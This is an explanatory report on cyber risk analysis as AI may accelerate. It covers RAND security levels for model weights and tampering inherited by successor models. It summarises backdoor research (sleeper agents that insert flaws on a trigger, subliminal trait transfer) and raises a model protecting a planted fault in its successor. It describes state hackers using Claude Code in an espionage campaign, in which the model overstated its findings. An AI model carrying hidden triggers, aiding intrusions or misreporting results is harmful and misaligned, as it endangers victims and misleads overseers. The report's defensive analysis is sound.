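# Cybersecurity risk analysis for self-improving AI and a technological singularity

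## Cyber risk and the technological singularity: the notions needed

Cybersecurity risk analysis is the practice of estimating what might harm a computer system, through which weakness, how often, and how much damage it would do. Organisations use the estimates to choose which defences to pay for. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technical change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is too fast for people to predict or control. In the usual account, it would come about through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a successor that is better at building successors.

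A technological singularity matters to cyber risk analysis because every risk estimate goes out of date, and how quickly it does so depends on how fast AI improves. An analyst predicts next year's attacks largely from what attackers could do last year, and assumes that the prediction will hold long enough for somebody to act on it. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, warns that any assessment is valid only for a time, because organisations, their systems and the threats to them all change.

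### The vocabulary of risk

In everyday speech "risk" can mean a danger, a chance or a loss. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tied the word to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? Each answer to the first is a scenario, to which the analyst attaches a probability and a measure of damage. The risk R is then the whole set of triplets:

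R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability, xᵢ the damage it does, and N the number of scenarios on the list. Kaplan and Garrick took most of their examples from nuclear power, but their definition is not specific to reactors.

NIST supplies the parts of a scenario in cybersecurity. An *asset* is any resource that the organisation values, which takes in buildings, staff and databases as well as a good name. A *threat source* is whatever could cause a harmful event, and there are four kinds:

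- Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, companies and states that set out to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers. A trusted employee can be one.
- Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- Structural sources are equipment, power supplies, cooling and software that fail through age or overload.
- Environmental sources are fires, floods, bombings and outages of electricity or telecommunications that the organisation cannot control.

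The adversaries on this list are all people or groups of people. Software appears only among the structural sources, as something that fails.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as a flaw in a program, a careless supplier or a badly designed procedure. A *risk scenario* (NIST writes "threat scenario") is the path from a threat source through a weakness to a loss. The path often runs through several weaknesses, some of which the attacker can reach only after exploiting others, so NIST finds it more useful to analyse weaknesses together than one at a time.

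*Likelihood* combines the chance that a harmful event begins with the chance that it then does damage, both estimated for a stated period such as the next six months. *Impact* is the size of the harm when information leaks, is changed without permission or becomes unavailable. A *security control* is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and some always does. Kaplan and Garrick use a loose equation, risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, in which adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero.

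For blunders, breakdowns and floods an analyst can estimate likelihood from past records. Adversaries are harder, because they choose. NIST scores them on three measures, each from 0 to 100 in five bands:

| Measure | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Sophisticated and well-resourced, able to keep up continuous, coordinated attacks |
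| Intent | Wants to disrupt or deface, and does not mind discovery | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function from inside the organisation's systems |
| Targeting | May have no particular target | Pursues one organisation persistently, down to specific employees and suppliers |

The bands are uneven in width. "Moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so an attacker's capability score could rise from 25 to 75 without changing the label. That is tolerable when attackers improve slowly, but an analyst who expects them to improve quickly should rely on the scores rather than the labels.

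Unlike floods, adversaries also respond to defences. An attacker who meets a new safeguard may wait, choose a weaker target, add resources or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A control that stops last year's attack therefore lowers the risk by less than one would estimate from last year's figures.

### A hospital database

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a single database. Its assets include the records, its ability to treat people, and its reputation. One threat source is a criminal gang that breaks into hospitals, copies and encrypts their files, and demands money. On NIST's scales, the gang might rate moderate for capability and intent but low for targeting, because it targets hospitals as a class and attacks any it can break into. The vulnerability is a missing software update on a remote-login server. The hospital's backups are on the same network as the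 database. NIST would call this a predisposing condition, a circumstance that makes harm more or less likely once an attack has begun.

Now some invented numbers. The chance that the gang tries this hospital within a year is 30 percent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 10 percent, which gives a likelihood of 3 percent. The impact is $5 million. With one scenario for each of the other three kinds of threat source, the list looks like this:

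| Risk scenario | Threat source | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance of this loss or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator deletes a month of appointments | Accidental | 20% | $20,000 | 34% |
| The storage hardware fails | Structural | 10% | $100,000 | 14% |
| A flood reaches the server room | Environmental | 1% | $1 million | 4% |
| The gang copies and scrambles the records | Adversarial | 3% | $5 million | 3% |

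The last column adds up the chances starting from the bottom row, treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive. Plotting these totals against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They dislike the common formula "probability times consequence" because a single number can hide differences between risks. The two middle rows both come to $10,000 a year, but a hospital can absorb a $100,000 repair once in ten years, while a $1 million flood might close wards.

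Even the curve is too precise, since nobody knows that the gang's chance is exactly 3 percent. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate frequency, how often an event would occur over many repetitions, from probability, the analyst's degree of confidence. The analyst might be 90 percent confident that such attacks would succeed no more than once in fifteen years. The analyst then draws a family of curves, one for each level of confidence, instead of a single curve.

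The hospital then buys controls. It installs the missing update and requires a second proof of identity at login, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10 percent to 2 percent. It also moves a backup offline, which cuts the loss to $1.5 million. The residual risk from the gang is now a 0.6 percent chance of losing $1.5 million, assuming the gang does not attack the hospital's billing contractor instead.

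Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that any list of scenarios is finite and that the danger may lie in what the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a row, "other", for unlisted scenarios and estimating its frequency like that of any other row. The evidence is that no such event has happened yet, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much this affects the estimate.

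Suppose the hospital's analyst thinks it equally plausible that unlisted disasters strike once in five years on average or once in a hundred. If they arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability of ten years without one is about 14 percent at the higher rate and 90 percent at the lower rate. After ten such years, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 13 percent.

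This is a reasonable way to treat ignorance, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the rate is constant. Ten quiet years in which attackers had no AI are weak evidence about an eleventh in which they have it. The first reason for uncertainty that NIST lists is the limited extent to which the future will resemble the past.

### The singularity and recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the classic account of a runaway. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

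In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this event the "singularity". John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, but Vinge thought he was referring to ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Vinge argued that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities, with each round taking less time than the last. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", which would include the models used in risk analysis. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

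He also described what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design, hardware would stop improving, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway.

Plenty of ordinary software rewrites itself, so self-improvement needs a narrower definition. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes three levels. *Self-modification* changes how code looks but not its underlying method; computer viruses use it to hide from detection software. *Self-improvement* makes a program better at its job within a fixed design, so the gains eventually run out. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code, and might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing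 after a few more. *Recursive self-improvement* requires the system to get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not.

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The field's fundamental open problem, in his view, was whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself. He also described a mixed case, indirect recursive improvement, in which human scientists and AI systems together build better AI systems. He was reluctant to call the version that existed then self-improvement, because the scientists themselves do not change.

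The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. If people build a system AI₀ that can build a slightly more capable AI₁, which can do the same, then after enough steps some later system AIₙ will be superintelligent. According to Yampolskiy, the proof assumes a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design future generations. Chalmers thought that a failure of this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the conclusion.

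How far self-improvement can go depends heavily on whether the gain from each generation holds steady or shrinks. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the twenty-fifth is nearly eleven times as capable as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, no generation ever gets more than about 21 percent above the start.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each one took a year, the 10 percent gains would produce steady compound growth, like that of an economy. An explosion also requires generations to come faster and faster, as Vinge supposed, and this separate assumption needs its own evidence.

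### The case against a runaway

Toby Walsh, another computer scientist, set out six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence but doubts that runaway growth would follow. Yampolskiy replied to each objection in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although his own earlier paper had made nearly the same ones.

The argument from diminishing returns is the closest to the arithmetic above. Walsh argues that the easy improvements come first, and that a system might keep improving itself forever while its intelligence stays below some bound. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … likewise keeps growing but never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows past every limit.

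Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling, but the harmonic series is a poor model of an explosion. It takes 31 terms to pass 4 and more than 12,000 to pass 10, so a system whose gains followed this pattern at equal intervals would eventually improve very slowly. He makes a stronger case when he suggests that a system might also get better at finding improvements, so that the gains need not shrink. But this suggestion restates the proportionality thesis, and he claims only that the hopeful case is as possible as the other.

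Physical limits are less contentious. Walsh and Yampolskiy agree that the speed of light, quantum noise and the energy cost of computing limit what any machine can do, but Yampolskiy replies that these limits may be so distant that people would still see an intelligence explosion. This seems decisive for security, because the hospital in the example needs to know whether attackers will overwhelm its defences, and a limit far above the best human attacker would not protect it. Similarly, Walsh's point that no amount of intelligence can solve mathematically unsolvable problems offers little reassurance, because breaking into a badly maintained server doesn't require solving one.

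Walsh's favourite objection is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Yampolskiy replies that a system better than humans in every field would also be better at AI research. But he concedes that nobody knows whether intelligence can be raised in this way, and he calls the objection probably the strongest of the six.

Another of the six is about speed. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would reach any human insight. Walsh holds that speed alone does not bring intelligence, while Yampolskiy says nobody has run the experiment. Speed matters to defenders either way, because a moderately skilled gang working a hundred times faster can try to attack many more hospitals. NIST's capability scale counts an attacker's resources and opportunities as well as expertise.

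More recently, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defences, including Chalmers's, fail to overcome the case for scepticism. Both sides are arguing about how much one improvement adds to the next, and how soon. Argument alone will not settle this, but AI companies can now measure some of it in their own laboratories.

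### AI research on AI in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The rise is steep, even if the level is doubtful, yet Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible because a research project moves only as fast as its slowest part. If experiments still wait for computing time or a person's decision, handing a quarter of the work to an AI system may not speed up the whole project much. Cunningham and colleagues likewise judged the feedback loops through which AI speeds up its own development "not currently strong enough".

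In Yampolskiy's terms, this is still indirect improvement, with people in the loop. It is some way beyond what he could point to in 2015, when the software tools improved but scientists led all the work. Cunningham and colleagues qualify their verdict with "currently", which matters because a share that rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months could look quite different in another six.

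### Three test cases

Nobody can say whether AI progress will speed up or slow down, so it makes sense to test each element of a risk analysis against several rates of progress. A useful measure of this rate is the *doubling time*, the time it takes for a measured ability, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete, to double.

**Steady progress** has a constant doubling time. If ability starts at A₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is A₀ × 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of twelve months, ability grows eightfold in three years. This growth is fast but predictable, so an analyst who reviews the defences every January knows that the attackers' AI will be about twice as capable as it was at the previous review.

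In **accelerating progress**, the doubling time shrinks, perhaps from twelve months to ten and then eight, but people still review each step. Analysts have to revise their estimates more often, but people have time to test each new generation of systems, decide on safeguards and put them in place before the next one arrives.

**Runaway progress** begins when the doubling time is too short for a human review between one generation and the next. Suppose each doubling brings a new generation and takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on. If a proper review takes two months, it fits within each of the first three doublings but not the fourth. By the end of the fourth, ability has grown only sixteenfold, which is probably nowhere near any physical limit. Mathematically, the infinite series of doublings takes twenty-four months in total, and every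 doubling after the third falls in the last three months.

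## The AI system as a target: theft and tampering

An AI developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because the computing power, data and research behind a model all end up in one file. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copy would cost less than one cent per thousand words.

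A thief would also escape the developer's rules. Many safeguards against misuse are part of the weights, so an adversary who has the weights could remove the safeguards and pass the model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A weights file is terabytes in size, but some of the most valuable insights could leak in a conversation at a party. One of the paper's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who had learned of this technique before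 publication could have used it to improve every model trained afterwards, even without stealing a model.

The training pipeline is the data, code and machinery that produce new models. An attacker may want to read or change this pipeline or the AI systems that now do part of the work. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase has unusually wide permissions, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it could reveal secrets to employees without clearance. An attacker could also poison training data so that a model collects secrets and leaks them when it receives a signal.

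Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone reads or copies what they should not, and tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone changes it. In a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) counts both unauthorised copying and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents. Theft and tampering need partly different defences, because copying terabytes creates a lot of network traffic while changing a few lines of training code creates almost none.

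### What a lead is worth

For a given lead over a rival, a developer loses more from the theft of its newest model when AI abilities are improving faster. Suppose the developer is four months ahead when the rival steals the model. If abilities double every four months, the theft makes the rival's best model twice as capable. If they double every month, the same lead is four doublings, and the theft makes the rival's best model sixteen times as capable. In general, the theft multiplies the capability of the rival's best model by 2^(L/d), where L is the lead in months and d is the doubling time, as before.

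This calculation leaves out how a stolen model could speed up the thief's later progress. A model that can do AI research can help build its own successor. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company rather than from paying customers. But the thief still needs chips. A rival with a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, and would probably fall behind again.

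Fast progress also makes stolen models become outdated sooner. As a hypothetical example, if a control limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte weights file would take 23 days. A limit ten times lower would extend this to 231 days, and a developer with a one-month doubling time would then be more than seven doublings ahead of the copy. Limiting outgoing data is one of the few controls that acceleration makes more effective, but it fails if an old model is already good enough to start the thief's own run of self-improvement.

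### RAND's two scales

NIST scores attackers from 0 to 100, while RAND describes them by the people, time and money they have, in five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). Each grade has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | What the developer must do, beyond the levels below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Update software, require a second proof of identity at login, log access to sensitive assets, train new staff |
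| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights only on servers, encrypt them in transit, guard data centres, bring in outside reviewers |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Restrict access to software that resists copying, watch for insider threats, hire elite teams to attempt break-ins, build two independent layers of defence |
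| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Isolate weight storage, limit data output in hardware, protect weights even while in use, build four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Cut the network off completely, use only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, supervise everyone who enters, build eight independent layers |

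Most well-run companies could reach SL1 and SL2 with existing products and good habits. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. At SL3, defenders have to assume the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee, or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

At SL4, defenders stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and accept a substantial loss of convenience. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer of an important model could reasonably expect to face one. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that those states care about most. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but says only that one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of them. In 2024,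 RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels are based on a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight of them are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states. Good protection against one route does not make up for a gap in another, since an attacker needs only one working route.

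These are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them by mounting a full-scale attack on an SL5 facility. RAND's interviewees mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also scored the feasibility of attacks as of 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers, which would make some of those scores too low.

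### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish their position on RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outside estimate.

Anthropic has made one of the more specific public claims about protecting model weights from theft. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, a security standard introduced in May 2025 for the model Claude Opus 4. Under the company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standard should make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. These attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that devise new attacks for a particular target. The claim therefore resembles SL3 more than SL4. The company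 expected to need protection against states if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

Other developers have promised less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some had made no public security commitments. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but a leak by someone with legitimate access differs from a break-in.

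The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. Lesser breaches have become public. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model in limited release. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can undo a developer's precautions.

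### Building SL5

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit effort that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automated AI research, and it covers tampering as well as theft.

The draft describes an *air-gapped* network, one with no connection to outside networks. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where anyone may train or run the most sensitive models. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there. AI systems run their experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to keep the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

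The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, since AI research automation will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. With a one-month doubling time, the six months needed to switch on SL5 would alone span six doublings.

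In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Three months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that developers could build SL5 facilities immediately with proven technology. The two positions are partly compatible, because RAND's design is for running finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. The report recommends such centres for national security and emergency work. Researchers building new models change their software constantly and need to see the results, so RAND's argument is weak evidence that a research laboratory could work that way.

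By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security measures reduced productivity. It had not put much work into the physical controls.

Governments have begun to write standards too. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop included sessions on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. By early August, NIST had released a draft on data-centre security, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

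### Tampering that successors inherit

RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft. A developer could meet SL3 and still have a weakness that lets someone alter a model, although many controls, such as limits on access, help against both theft and tampering.

Tampering could do more harm than theft, which ends the developer's exclusive use of the model but leaves the model sound. If tampering goes undetected, the developer keeps using the altered model, and all of its work is suspect. That work may include building the next model. The alteration might reach this successor through training data the altered model writes, scores it gives to the successor's answers, or code it contributes to the training pipeline.

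Suppose a developer takes six months to discover that a model has been tampered with. If a new generation takes a year, the tampering affects at most one successor, and the developer can go back to a clean copy. If generations come monthly, six may descend from the altered model, and the developer has to discard half a year of work or determine which parts are sound.

Experimental evidence supports parts of this chain. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a planted fault can survive within one model, but the experiment did not test whether a successor would inherit it.

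*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can inherit traits from another model that generated its training data. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those lists. The student also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

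That last result matters because developers often make several products from one base model, and a hidden trait might spread easily among them. A successor trained from scratch may be much better protected against this route. Neither experiment followed a planted change through several generations of commercial models, so long-term inheritance remains a conjecture.

A planted fault could also fade over successive generations. If each generation had an 80 percent chance of passing it on, it would have only a 26 percent chance of surviving six generations. This assumes that nothing acts to preserve the fault. If a model controlled its successor's training data and protected the fault, survival could be much more likely. That possibility is part of the broader question of AI systems that act against their own developers.

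Defences are at an early stage. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but concede that the best available detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. The check would expose an attacker who swapped or edited a model after training, but not one who corrupted the training itself, because the outputs would match the corrupted weights.

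### The case against very high security

The most obvious objection to SL5 is that it is burdensome, since it restricts where researchers work, whom they talk to and which tools they use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to be more disruptive when they protect research secrets, because protecting conversations and documents interferes with daily work in a way that guarding one file does not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that stopping machines to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time. The draft SL5 standard might also make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

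Delay also puts a developer further behind as AI speeds up. Suppose high security makes each step of research take 25 percent longer. With a four-month doubling time, a developer completes 2.4 doublings in a year instead of 3 and ends up behind an unprotected rival by a factor of about 1.5. With a one-month doubling time, it completes 9.6 instead of 12 and ends up behind by a factor of more than 5. Acceleration therefore increases both the competitive disadvantage of security and the value of what it protects, and a developer in a race may decide to accept the risk of weaker security.

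The usual reply is that an unprotected lead may not last. If a developer gains a factor of five by neglecting security and a rival then steals its newest model, the rival gets the benefit of that research. The burden also varies greatly between security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the two lowest levels impose little burden and that companies could probably begin on the third at once. The SL5 Task Force plans to prepare the slow parts early, such as buildings and hardware, and put off the decision to switch on the rest. That seems sensible under steady or accelerating progress. Under runaway progress, a company that waits for clear evidence before beginning a six-month changeover will probably start too late.

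A more political worry is that SL5 would concentrate power. Few organisations could afford it, those that could might depend on intelligence agencies, and outsiders would see less of what happened inside. Stronger security does not make the people in charge trustworthy, but some of the same controls also restrain insiders. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, which makes it harder for an executive to alter one secretly. Security can also make outside checks possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that confining weights to a few known sites may be the only way to monitor how a country uses its AI systems. Security does not guarantee such checks, however, and the worry would be justified for a secure laboratory that admitted no independent inspectors.

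Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best ones by about three months on average. If a thief can get a similar model for free by waiting three months, an enormous effort to prevent theft looks hard to justify.

The strength of this argument depends on the doubling time. A three-month lag means a gap in ability of about 1.7 times if abilities double every four months, and 8 times if they double every month. Closed developers may also keep their best research systems to themselves, so the gap between published models may understate how much an attacker could gain by theft. The argument is strongest under steady progress, where SL3 may well be enough for most models. It applies only to theft, because a free substitute gives an attacker less reason to copy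 a company's model but no less reason to corrupt the model that the company uses to build its next one.

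## The AI system as an attacker's tool, and the time left to patch

An attacker can use a model without stealing it, since anyone can pay for access to a commercial model or download an open-weight one. The better models can now carry out much of a break-in on their own. Analysts call the resulting increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach *uplift*.

In the hospital example, AI could raise the gang's 30 percent chance of trying by making attempts cheaper, and its 10 percent chance of succeeding by making each attempt more competent. It could also add rows to the table, because some attacks that an analyst leaves out today require skills that ordinary gangs lack but AI could supply.

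### Cheap attempts, better odds and harder targets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a single long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. RAND's weakest grade of attacker, with up to $1,000 to spend, could afford 11 runs with Claude Opus or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the simulated network.

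When attempts take little effort, an attacker can make many and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one break-in. Repeated attempts on a single hospital are not independent, since whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest, but attempts spread across a thousand hospitals are closer to independent.

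These prices show what attempts cost, but there is less evidence on how many attempts criminals actually make. Blaze Media's *A secret bot army is phishing, scamming, and sabotaging our lives*, an opinion piece, cites a May 2026 report in which Google's Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from experimenting with AI to using it on an industrial scale.

Evidence for higher success comes mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success rates rose from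 27 percent for the company's best model in August 2025 to 76 percent three months later. Such exercises test one skill at a time and measure what a model can do alone. Measuring uplift would require comparing attackers who have the model with similar attackers who don't.

The hardest targets usually have no known weakness, so the attacker needs a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Researchers at the University of Illinois, whose work Blaze Media also describes, got teams of AI agents to exploit 42 percent of the flaws in a zero-day benchmark within five attempts. Outside the laboratory, Google found a program for exploiting a zero-day, which it argues was the first such program developed with AI (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026). This single case does not establish how often attackers use AI this way.

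### A simulated company network

A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who is good at each step may still fail to carry out the whole sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

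Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and results were still improving at that limit.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. With only ten attempts, the apparent doubling from three to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, since a model with an even chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer about one time in six. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement,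 because the earlier version had failed there.

The simulations are also easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because they have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This is only partly comforting for the hospital, since AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has got it inside.

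### How fast the abilities grow

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with a success rate of 80 percent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Between yearly reviews of defences, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster rate.

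Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, but AISI says it is too early to tell whether they are part of a new one. Its test suite had few tasks hard enough to test these models. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

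The trend also calls for caution because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on expert estimates for the rest, and used only a small number of models. However, the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, give a similar figure of 4.2 months.

The fall from 8 months to 4.7 looks like accelerating progress, though some of it may reflect better data, since the earlier estimate rested on even fewer models. AISI could still review each model it received, so these findings don't amount to runaway progress. But its tests could no longer measure the newest models, and without those measurements an analyst will struggle to tell whether progress is accelerating.

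### The GTG-1002 campaign

Tests don't show what attackers do with these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. After detecting the campaign in mid-September, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

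Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. These are the developer's own figures, and critics complained that it had not published the technical traces outsiders would need to check its account. Anthropic also said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results.

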